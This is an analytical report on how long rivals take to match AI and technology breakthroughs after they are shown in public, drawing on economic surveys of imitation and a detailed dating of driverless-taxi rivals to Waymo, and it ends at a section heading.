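# AI breakthroughs that rivals took years to match after a public demonstration

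## What a follower's lag is and how to date it

A follower's lag is the time a rival takes to match a capability after the leader publicly demonstrates it. These lags vary widely in AI. Rival language models of similar ability tend to appear within months of each other. But Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept its lead in driverless taxis for years. Google also kept a lead for years with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for neural networks, as did its laboratory DeepMind, on some measures, with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone who estimates how long a company or country will keep an advantage in AI is assuming some lag, whether or not they state it.

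The long lags are puzzling because the rivals already knew that the capability was achievable. They could ride in the taxi or look up the test results. Whether something can be done is often among the hardest things to find out, yet some rivals still needed years after a demonstration had shown that it could.

### The "four-minute mile" claim

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the classic case for expecting short lags in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He compared research to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it is not gibberish. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is, he wrote, already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He argued that the one secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once that was known, Wiener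 expected others to build one within "merely a few years", because many countries had able scientists and laboratories. He dismissed the idea that a lack of American "know-how" would hold them up.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but even taken literally it allows for long lags. If the leader spent ten years on the work and a demonstration saves the follower half of it, a follower working at the same pace still needs five years. To cut the lag to months, the follower must also spend more, work faster or pick up hints about the method.

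Writers on AI now make the same argument using the four-minute mile instead of the bomb. On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister ran the first officially recognised mile in under four minutes. In the usual telling, everyone had thought this impossible, and many runners followed once he had done it. *The 4 Minute Mile Effect*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, generalises the story to say that one person who breaks a perceived limit enables others to break it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, applies the claim to AI laboratories. It says that after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others realise they can do it too and pour effort into reimplementation. This means building the system again from its published description or observed behaviour, without the original code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

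The athletic record supports the metaphor less well than its popularity suggests. Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) found that only one other man, the Australian John Landy, broke four minutes in the rest of the 1954 season. He did it only 46 days after Bannister, but he was already close. Three more men broke four minutes in 1955, all in the same race, and the total after two and a half years was ten. One commenter under *The 4 Minute Mile Effect* points out that Bannister made his attempt in May because he expected Landy to succeed that year. Another suspects there is nothing to explain, because when times are improving steadily, many runners will soon beat any round number that the first one has beaten.

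The 1,500-metre record is a better check than anyone's recollections on whether disbelief held the milers back. The race is slightly shorter than a mile, and a time of about 3:42 is equivalent to a four-minute mile but had no legend attached to it. If disbelief had been the obstacle, the 1,500-metre record should have run ahead of the mile record. Science of Running shows that the two moved together, and that both stood still from the mid-1940s until 1954. It attributes the stall to the Second World War, which interrupted most runners' careers, and to a 1946 ban on the two Swedes who had been trading the mile record. Bannister later called the four-minute mile "more of a psychological barrier than a physical barrier", according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Sir Roger Bannister's "Miracle" on the Track*, but his 1955 memoir reportedly dismissed the idea that informed people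 had ever thought it impossible.

Magness, in *The Belief Effect...Actually*, argues for a narrower claim, that another person's success helps mainly those who are near enough to see themselves doing the same. Three of the first five men to run a mile in under four minutes were British and shared a coach, Franz Stampfl, and one of them, Chris Chataway, had set the pace for Bannister's record. Magness was writing just after Sabastian Sawe ran the first official marathon in under two hours, in spring 2026. Yomif Kejelcha also finished in under two hours, about a dozen seconds behind him. Seeing Sawe finish can't explain so short a lag, because Kejelcha was already capable of running that time.

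A similar condition applies to AI. In *Model capabilities and four minute mile*, the blogger sriramk attributes the clustering of leading language models to intense competition, shared ideas and roughly similar access to money and computing power, and adds that leads last longer in many other technology industries. Wiener's forecast also depended on talent and laboratories being widely distributed. So the claim gives good reason to expect short lags where rivals were close behind and mainly lacked confidence that the thing could be done, but much less reason where they lacked something else.

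Even a short lag is weak evidence that the demonstration helped the follower catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better hardware and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so that more developers can afford that level over time. A follower could therefore reach the leader's old level without learning anything from the leader. The lag also has a minimum length. Epoch AI notes that a lab that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months.

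### Demonstration, follower and matching

A public demonstration shows outsiders that a capability is achievable, whether or not the leader discloses its method. A company's unsupported claim that it has something working in the laboratory does not count. A follower is a rival trying to reach the same capability after the leader has shown it, even if the rival began work before the demonstration.

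A follower matches a leader when it reaches the leader's demonstrated level on a stated test, which is a stricter standard than people often apply. Seven months after DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, an academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate system that is often cited as a fast replication. Epoch AI, reading the values off a published chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2 on an average score for how closely predicted protein structures agree with the real ones. Matching AlphaFold 2 therefore took longer than seven months, though nobody could have known when RoseTTAFold was published how much longer it would take.

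A follower's lag ends when it reaches the level the leader originally demonstrated. The leader has usually improved on it by then, so a rival that takes two years to reach that level may be further behind than ever. The end of the lag doesn't mean that the follower has caught up with the leader's current work.

### Four possible end dates

An invented example illustrates the choice of end date. In March 2018, a company called Alder invites journalists to a hotel, where its robot cleans 100 rooms without help and 95 of them pass the hotel's inspection. A rival called Birch then goes through the following stages.

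| Date | What Birch achieves | Kind of end date | Lag from March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | It films its own robot cleaning a room | First similar demonstration | 1 year |
| September 2020 | It lets any hotel hire the robot | First product open to the public | 2½ years |
| March 2022 | An outside institute tests the robot on 100 rooms, and 95 pass | Parity on an independent test | 4 years |
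| March 2024 | Its robots clean as many rooms a month as Alder's | Parity in scale of use | 6 years |

One writer can say that Birch copied Alder within a year and another that it took six, and both can be right because they are answering different questions. The film of March 2019 establishes that Birch has the general idea, though Birch chose the room and could discard failed takes. The opening to hotels is harder to stage because strangers now use the robot in conditions Birch doesn't control, but it may still clean worse than Alder's did. Only the institute's test establishes a match in the strict sense. Parity in scale matters to someone asking how long Alder will dominate the market, but it depends on money, factories and demand as much as on the robot. The standard for parity also changes over time, since Birch has to equal whatever Alder is doing in 2024. These events can also happen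 in a different order, since Birch might have passed the test before it had anything to sell.

The start date is just as easy to shift. If Alder itself only began hiring out robots in March 2020, Birch's lag from one public opening to the other is six months. That is a fair comparison of two products, but setting it beside the six-year figure without giving both start dates will cause confusion, so a lag is usable only when it is reported with its start date, its end date and its test.

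### Where the dates mislead

A leader usually finishes its work before showing it, which makes followers look closer than they were. If Alder's robot had been cleaning 95 rooms in 100 in a closed building since March 2016, then Birch reached that level six years after Alder did, although its lag from the demonstration is only four years. Other laboratories followed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), within months, but Epoch AI cautions that OpenAI had probably finished it some time before the announcement. A follower may also have started work before the demonstration. If Birch had begun in 2015, its lag would not measure the time needed to copy the robot, just as Landy's 46 days do not measure the time needed to learn to run.

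When a follower has not yet matched the leader, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for its lag, and statisticians call the case right-censored. Leaving these cases out makes followers look faster than they are. Suppose that five companies chase Alder, that three of them match it after one, two and three years, and that the other two are still trying after six. The finished cases average two years. Counting the two unfinished cases at six years each raises the average to 3.6 years, which is still too low because both lags will be longer than six years. The median is three years however long those two companies take, since both have already taken more than three. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that began with the study of lifespans, extends this reasoning to larger and messier sets of cases.

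The choice of cases can cause a larger error than either of these. If rivals match 90 out of 100 demonstrations after one year and the other ten after six, the average lag is a year and a half. Someone who looks only for slow cases will find the ten and report an average of six years, even though every figure on the list is correct. Bannister's mile is an example of the same mistake in the other direction, since people remember it because others followed. Motivational speakers do not mention Gunder Hägg, the first man to run 5,000 metres in under 14 minutes, whose record then stood for twelve years, as Science of Running points out.

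Driverless taxis, TPUs and AlphaFold attract attention here because rivals were slow to match them. Studying such cases can show that long lags happen and what delayed the rivals, but not how common long lags are. Identifying causes also requires comparison with fast cases. Companies chasing the leading language models caught up quickly even though they also had to pay for costly hardware, so the cost of hardware alone may not explain a long lag.

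It also matters whether the rival was trying. Hägg's record lasted partly because most of the world's runners were caught up in the war, so the length of the gap doesn't show how hard 14 minutes was to beat. A company may also leave a capability alone because it sees no profit in it, or because buying from the leader is cheaper than building. Only an attempt that falls short shows difficulty, and attempts leave traces such as budgets, hires, announced deadlines and products that disappointed. Without those, a long gap may reflect only a lack of interest. The distinction isn't always clear, because a rival that stayed out over the price wasn't trying, but the price is part of what makes a capability hard to copy.

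### The kinds of evidence

Economic theory and surveys of industrial firms can show what copying usually costs and how long it usually takes across many products, but most of those products have little in common with AI. Case histories, such as those of driverless taxis and TPUs, can date each stage and identify what delayed a particular rival, but not how common such delays are. Scientific systems like AlphaFold allow a stricter comparison, because outside researchers can rebuild the system and run the original and the copy on the same problems. This shows whether the copy is as accurate as the original, but not who can use the system. Enough language models have been released and scored on common tests to calculate typical lags and see whether they are growing or shrinking, but these results only describe a field in which several well-funded laboratories were already close behind the leader.

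## Theory and industry surveys on the cost of copying

Wiener guessed that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is halfway to finding it. Economists have studied a similar advantage by asking manufacturers about finished products, and found that an imitator spends on average about a third less money and time than the innovator. The saving varies so much between products that the reasons for the variation matter more than the average.

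### The cost and time of imitation

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared innovators' and imitators' costs for 48 new products from American makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted everything a legal imitator has to pay for, from applied research to the factory and the launch. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long.

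Individual products were often far from these averages. *コピーの実態* (Nishimura 2018), a Japanese review of research on copying, gives the full distribution. Nine of the 48 products cost the imitator less than 40 per cent of what the innovator had spent, and seven cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield found that in many of the expensive cases, the innovator had gained know-how, not revealed in its patents, from developing and making related products.

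Imitators saved most where applied research made up a large share of the innovator's costs. In the statistical analysis that Nishimura summarises, each percentage-point increase in that share lowered the imitation-cost ratio by about 0.7 points. A legal requirement for clinical trials raised the ratio by 31 points, presumably because imitators had to run their own trials. So a follower can skip much of the search for something that works, but it still has to build and test its own version.

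These imitation times differ from a follower's lag, which runs from the innovator's launch. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, measures from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the date its product goes on sale. If the innovator took five years, an imitator at the average ratio takes three and a half. Its lag is three and a half years if it began on the day of the launch, but only a year and a half if it began two years earlier. Putting a product on sale is also easier than matching the original's performance.

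No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so Mansfield and his colleagues used the innovators' estimates of what copying would take. This is better than leaving those products out, but an innovator can only guess at a rival's costs.

### How soon rivals know and how long they need

Rivals usually learn what an innovator is doing long before they can match it. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. According to Nishimura, they got the information from suppliers, customers and patent filings, and by taking products apart. If a product takes several years to develop, rivals may therefore start work before the public sees it.

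Firms take longer to use leaked knowledge than to learn of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of knowledge by the delay before others cite it, and estimates that delay between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures are higher than Mansfield's partly because a firm has to do and write up its own work before it can cite anyone.

The best figures on copying times come from a Yale survey of 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, reported by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The executives estimated how long a capable firm would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough "to have a significant impact on the market". The table shows the number of industries by median answer for new products.

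| Time needed to duplicate | Major, patented | Major, unpatented | Typical, patented | Typical, unpatented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 2 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 6 | 22 | 39 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 64 | 89 | 72 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 40 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Timely duplication not possible | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Executives usually said that copying a major unpatented product would take one to three years. Executives in only three of the 129 industries thought it would take more than five years or couldn't be done in time. For patented products, that number rose to 17. Swiss firms surveyed for Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* (1991) gave somewhat shorter times, about 16 months for a major unpatented innovation and ten months for a typical one.

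On this evidence, a lag of more than five years is unusual in almost every industry. But the executives described typical cases, and the median of their answers does not show exceptions. If rivals in an industry took two years to copy nearly every product but fifteen years to copy one, that industry would still appear in the row for one to three years.

The executives also thought that few firms could copy an innovation at all, usually three to five for a major one and six to ten for a typical one. Levin and colleagues did not ask how long the other firms in the industry would have taken.

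### Head starts, secrecy and patents

Managers in most industries do not rate patents, the best-known legal barrier to copying, very highly. Mansfield reports that about 60 per cent of the patented products in the 1981 sample had imitators within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, and by about 30 per cent for drugs.

The Yale executives rated several ways of protecting a new product on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Patents averaged 4.3, lead time (the head start from being first) 5.4, and sales and service efforts 5.6. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues say this is because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical. In other industries, competitors can often "invent around" a patent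 by reaching the same result in a legally different way.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, put similar questions to industrial laboratories in 1994 and received 1,478 responses. They asked what share of a laboratory's innovations each method had protected, which is easier to interpret than a rating out of seven. Firms in most industries relied least on patents and most on secrecy and lead time. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied chiefly on lead time, and semiconductor firms chiefly on both lead time and secrecy. Firms also used secrecy to protect new products much more than they had at the time of the Yale survey.

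The executives rated how well each method protected profits, so their ratings don't measure how long leaders in these industries stay ahead. A firm can profit well from a head start of a few months if it wins the customers before rivals arrive. When Levin and colleagues compared the ratings for lead time with the reported duplication times, they found almost no correlation.

### The shrinking wait for the first competitor

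The surveys describe only the later twentieth century, but *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001), by Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort, covers 46 major product innovations going back to 1887. The interval between a product's commercial introduction and the arrival of later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort point to the easier movement of knowledge and skilled people between firms, and to growth in the number of firms able to enter a new market.

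Some of the early intervals may be long because few people wanted the product, so nobody was trying to copy it. The figures show clearly that firms came to face competitors much sooner, but not how quickly those competitors matched the pioneer.

Lee, Smith and Grimm (2003), whose results Nishimura summarises, studied 82 new products in brewing, long-distance telephony and personal computers. Rivals copied radical products sooner and more often than other products, perhaps because they feared falling too far behind. The researchers had expected slower copying, because the profitability of radical products is hard to judge. If the same pattern holds in AI, followers should put more effort into matching a breakthrough than an ordinary improvement, and lack of interest would be a less likely explanation for a long lag.

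### Complementary assets and absorptive capacity

David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that the firm that invents something often fails to make the most money from it because the invention needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service, which another firm may own. EMI, a British company, pioneered the CT scanner, which builds images of the inside of the body from X-rays. It began selling them in the United States in 1973 but had little experience of selling and servicing hospital equipment there. Within six years it had lost the lead to companies that had that experience, and two years later it was out of the business.

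Complementary assets therefore delay a follower only when the leader has them and the follower does not. In EMI's case, they helped the followers. They also matter more for matching the leader's scale of use than for matching its results on an independent test.

Cohen and colleagues found some support for Teece in their survey. Laboratories that relied on sales, service and manufacturing capabilities also tended to rely on lead time, which suggests that a head start is worth more to a firm that can quickly make and sell its inventions. But the pattern comes from managers' answers, which can't show whether these capabilities lengthened anyone's head start.

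A follower must also be able to understand what it sees. In a 1990 paper titled "Absorptive Capacity", Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so research produces both new products and the ability to learn from other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see which outside developments matter, and may never catch up.

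The Yale executives' answers fit this account. When asked how firms learn about a rival's new product, they rated independent research highest, at an average of 5.0 out of 7, followed by taking the product apart (4.8) and buying a licence (4.6). The respondents ran research departments, so they may have overrated research, but their view would explain why they counted so few capable imitators. It also fits Magness's claim that one runner's success mainly helps others who are already close. Only firms that have done similar work can learn much from a public demonstration.

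### Know-how that was not in the papers

Even a capable follower may be unable to reproduce a result from the leader's publications alone. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. It was fairly simple and written descriptions were available, but Collins's interviews with the scientists showed that no laboratory had got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a change of job. Talking to someone who knew the subject but had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even after contact with a successful builder.

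The missing information was tacit knowledge, which people have but do not convey in their papers and patents. Sometimes they don't know they have it. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins describes how the wires between certain components of the laser had to be short, although early builders did not realise this mattered. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser would get the length right by accident, but a scientist working from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong, because the diagram does not show how long the wires are.

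The laboratories Collins studied could telephone each other because they were not commercial rivals. A company usually has to get this kind of knowledge by hiring, as Uber did when it recruited from Google's car project. Executives in the Yale survey rated hiring an innovator's researchers as only moderately effective, at 4.1 out of 7 for new products.

Attempts to find the same effect across many innovations have been less successful. Nishimura describes a 1995 study in which Zander and Kogut assessed how easily 35 important Swedish innovations could be written down and taught. The easier ones spread faster within the company that owned them, but Zander and Kogut found no statistically significant link between these traits and how soon competitors copied an innovation. With only 35 cases, they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, Collins's study is better evidence that tacit knowledge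 can delay a competent laboratory than that it usually determines how long industrial rivals take to copy an innovation.

### Many choices that depend on each other

In the Yale survey, some products, including guided missiles, welding apparatus and food-processing machinery, were expensive to copy even though patents protected them poorly. Levin and colleagues suggest that these products are so complex that reverse-engineering them is inherently expensive.

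Jan Rivkin offered a more precise explanation in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000). He treated a business strategy as a set of decisions and varied how many other decisions each one depended on. A follower can improve independent decisions one at a time until it reaches the best combination, but when decisions depend on each other, a good choice may work only in combination with several others. Suppose Birch, the invented hotel-robot company, copies Alder's lighter robot arm but keeps its own motor and software. The arm may shake, and Birch may conclude that the lighter arm was a mistake.

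A follower that makes one change at a time can get stuck when its decisions are closely linked. With 20 decisions and two options for each, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. In the extreme case, where the value of every choice depends on all the others and the values are random, about one combination in 21 is better than every combination that differs from it by a single choice. A follower could stop improving at any of these roughly 50,000 combinations, even if much better ones exist. Rivkin found in simulations that copying the leader directly was also risky when decisions were closely linked, because a few small mistakes could eliminate much of the benefit.

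A long list of choices is hard to copy perfectly because the probabilities of copying each one correctly multiply. Michael Porter used this reasoning in *What Is Strategy?* (1996). If a follower copies each of 20 choices correctly with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Small gains in accuracy raise that chance sharply, to 36 per cent at 0.95 per choice and 82 per cent at 0.99.

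The 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 choices right matters only if the follower needs every one to be right. The follower also has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least 18 right, and if each choice adds its own small benefit, 18 may be nearly as good as 20. But Rivkin argues that when the choices depend on each other, two errors can undo the benefit of the other 18.

The assumption that errors are independent often fails, because one cause can affect many choices at once. Suppose half of all followers have hired someone who built the original and copy each choice correctly with probability 0.99, while the other half do so with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but about 42 per cent of followers now get every choice right, nearly all of them from the half that hired such a person. A follower that lacks a crucial piece of knowledge can likewise get a whole group of choices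 wrong.

The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If a follower could check each choice separately and retry each wrong one once, its accuracy per choice would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and its chance of getting all 20 right would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. Interdependence makes such checking difficult, because a poor result does not show which choice caused it, and correcting one error may bring no improvement until another is corrected. Even without retries, if five rivals each make one independent attempt at the original odds, the chance that at least one gets everything right is about 48 per cent.

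A follower doesn't have to make the same choices as the leader, since a different design may perform just as well. Rivkin's argument is therefore strongest where few combinations of choices work well, and a product having many parts isn't enough for it to apply.

### When a rival cannot buy the product

The surveys rely on managers' impressions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Once Levin and colleagues allowed for this disagreement, the differences between industries in the cost of copying were no longer statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, though most of the differences in copying time still were. They also surveyed only firms with publicly traded securities, which left out many start-ups. The later survey by Cohen and colleagues is a limited guide to breakthroughs because, as they point out, its percentages count every innovation equally, although a tenth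 of a firm's innovations might account for nine-tenths of the value.

The respondents were also manufacturers, most of whose products a competitor could buy and dismantle. A competitor cannot do that with a driverless taxi service, or with a language model that customers reach only over the internet. In this respect both resemble a new manufacturing process, which a company can use in its own factory while selling only the results. The Yale executives rated secrecy as more effective for processes (4.3) than for products (3.6), and thought that taking a product apart revealed less about how it was made than about the product itself.

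The executives gave almost the same duplication times for processes as for products, so the figures for products may not understate the lags to expect for such systems. For a major innovation without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries for processes and in 89 for products. The median answer was more than three years, or that timely copying was impossible, in 23 industries for processes and 15 for products.

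## Driverless taxis: when rivals reached each stage

It is roughly known when each company began carrying passengers in driverless taxis, but a rival's gap behind Waymo depends on whether it is measured from Waymo's first driverless ride or from when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Baidu, a Chinese internet company that runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, launched driverless taxis about seven years after the ride and about two years after the opening. Tesla launched its own more than ten years after the ride and more than five years after the opening.

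### Waymo's two start dates

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a small driverless car called Firefly. Waymo (2020) calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Google, which then ran the project, did not disclose the ride until December 2016, when it turned the project into a separate company. Counting a rival's lag from the ride, rather than from this public disclosure, therefore makes it 14 months too long.

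Waymo began carrying selected passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and in November that year announced it was testing minivans there with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2020, 5 to 10 per cent of its rides had no driver, but these were only for passengers who had signed non-disclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020 it opened driverless rides to members of its public service, who could bring friends and tell anyone about the trip. It took on new customers over the following weeks.

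It makes sense to compare a rival's first driverless ride with the 2015 ride, which showed that a car could complete a single trip arranged by its makers. A rival's public service can be compared with the 2020 opening, which first showed that driverless cars could serve paying strangers every day.

### The rivals' dates

The table gives each rival's date for three stages, with the lag in years in brackets.

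| Company | First driverless ride (from October 2015) | Driverless service open to the public (from October 2020) | Driverless rides for a fare (from October 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2021 (6.1) | February 2022 (1.3) | June 2022 (1.7) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | July 2022 (6.8) | July 2022 (1.8) | July 2022 (1.8) |
| Zoox | February 2023 (7.3) | September 2025 (4.9) | August 2026 (5.8) |
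| Tesla | January 2026 (10.3) | January 2026 (5.3) | 2026 (at least 5.3) |
| Argo AI | May 2022, staff only (6.6) | Never; closed October 2022 (over 2.0) | Never (over 2.0) |
| Uber | Never; sold its unit December 2020 (over 5.2) | Never (over 0.2) | Never (over 0.2) |

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the quickest to open to the public. It offered free rides in San Francisco from February 2022 and charged fares from June. The paid service at first ran only at night and at no more than 30 miles an hour, so Cruise had a similar product to Waymo's but had not clearly reached the same level.

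The July 2022 date for Baidu comes from CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). Baidu's cars in Beijing still carried an employee in the passenger seat that month, as did those of Pony.ai, another Chinese company that started a similar service there at the same time. Baidu began paid rides with no staff aboard in Wuhan and Chongqing in August, and using that date would give the same lags after rounding. The two-year figure is the fairer comparison of products because the seven-year figure compares Baidu's commercial service with one man's ride.

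Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. It carried employees on a public road in California in February 2023 and began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), an article in an industry newsletter, dates Zoox's first paid rides in Las Vegas to August 2026. Its San Francisco rides were still free then, because California does not let companies in its pilot programme charge fares. Whether a company charges fares can therefore depend more on regulation than on how well its cars drive.

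Tesla opened its Austin service in mid-2025 with an employee in each car. It dates its driverless record from 22 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Few cars can have been driverless at first, since Compton (2026) reports only 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. In August, Bonk (2026) still treated a fully driverless Austin fleet as news in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Measured from August 2026, Tesla's lag is nearly six years.

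Cruise and Baidu opened driverless services to the public within two years of Waymo, while Zoox and Tesla took about five. The average was 3.3 years, but none of the four was close to it. Executives in the Yale survey usually said that copying a major unpatented product took one to three years. Cruise and Baidu fit that range, but Zoox and Tesla would have been slow in almost any industry the survey covered.

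### Companies that gave up

Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020, two months after Waymo's public opening. We can therefore learn almost nothing from Uber's exit about how long a rival needed after 2020, though by then Uber had gone more than five years since the Austin ride without a driverless service. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen financed, got as far as carrying its own staff in driverless cars before it closed in October 2022. Three weeks later, the investor Christopher Hohn wrote to Alphabet's chief executive that "enthusiasm for self-driving cars has collapsed and competitors have exited the market", according to The Road to Autonomy.

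Cruise lasted longer. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

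Leaving out failed robotaxi companies can make followers look slower than they were. A list of only the companies operating in 2026 would omit Cruise, the fastest follower to open to the public. Its short lag still counts, though Cruise also shows that a company can reach a stage quickly and be unable to stay there.

### Rides and distances in late 2026

The table omits parity in scale of use, which neither Zoox nor Tesla has come near. Counting from October 2020, their lags on that measure were already more than six years by December 2026. Waymo gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June 2026 with 3,500 vehicles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. It gave about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Waymo was in 15 markets by December 2026, according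 to the same summary.

The best recent count comes from California, where Waymo must report its rides to a regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Ridership had been lower in July and August than in June. Waymo drove nearly half of its miles in the state between July and September without a passenger, and its mileage was growing faster than its ridership.

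Apollo Go is much closer to Waymo in scale than Tesla or Zoox is. It gave 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025, or about 260,000 a week, and 300,000 in its busiest week. CleanTechnica reports that it passed 20 million total rides in early 2026, only months after Waymo did in December 2025. Because Waymo's weekly rides had grown so quickly, Apollo Go may well have led in total rides earlier and then fallen behind, at least if rides with staff aboard count.

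Baidu published distances but no ride totals in its results for the second and third quarters of 2026. In August, Baidu (2026) reported more than 240 million driverless kilometres, or about 149 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, Waymo would have passed 149 million miles in about November 2025, which puts Baidu's Apollo Go about nine months behind in total distance.

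That gap was probably widening. In November Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres worldwide for the third quarter. Waymo drove nearly 54 million kilometres (33.3 million miles) in California alone in those three months. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by then, but that count includes cities such as London and Hong Kong where it was still testing, so it is a poor measure of the size of the service.

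Axios also ranks Pony.ai and WeRide, two other Chinese companies, ahead of Tesla and Zoox. The ranking comes from Autnmy AI, the research firm behind The Road to Autonomy, and gives most weight to driverless operation, scale and revenue. A comparison of American companies alone would leave out three of Waymo's nearest followers.

Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*. In November 2026 it began offering rides in Santa Monica to employees and their friends and families, and planned to open a public waiting list in 2027. It has named Atlanta, Miami and Austin as its next cities for public service.

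In September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the service started in Austin and reached Dallas in November, and that Tesla announced a 10 December launch in Miami. Tesla also launched robotaxis in San Antonio on 9 November.

### Registered, active and driverless vehicles

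In November 2026, Tesla matched Waymo's scale in Texas by number of registered vehicles. The state publishes a register of the vehicles that each company may run without a driver. Tesla's total rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Tesla overtook Waymo on 10 November, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026).

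But a registered car may be in storage or undergoing tests. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the register in late November. Tesla had added 285 of those cars on 26 November, three days before the article, so few people had been able to see them. Without that batch, the share logged rises to about 63 per cent. Riders will also have missed some working cars, so their log gives a minimum for how many had been in use, not the number active on any one day.

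An active car may also have an employee in it. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area have one in the driver's seat and run on the kind of permit that a limousine company holds, so they don't belong in a count of driverless vehicles. A mile counts as driverless if nobody in the car can take over, even if staff help remotely. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides.

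Distance driven gives a very different picture from the register. Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin. In the third quarter, Waymo covered that distance in California about every nine days.

In early December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised driving. Tesla's online counter of driverless miles was at about 3.6 million on 25 October and rising by roughly half a million a week. At that pace it would have reached only about 6.6 million by the time of the claim. Either Tesla's driverless cars were covering more than twice as many miles a day as in October, which is possible given how many cars it had added, or the 10 million includes miles with a supervisor.

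### California's freeway order

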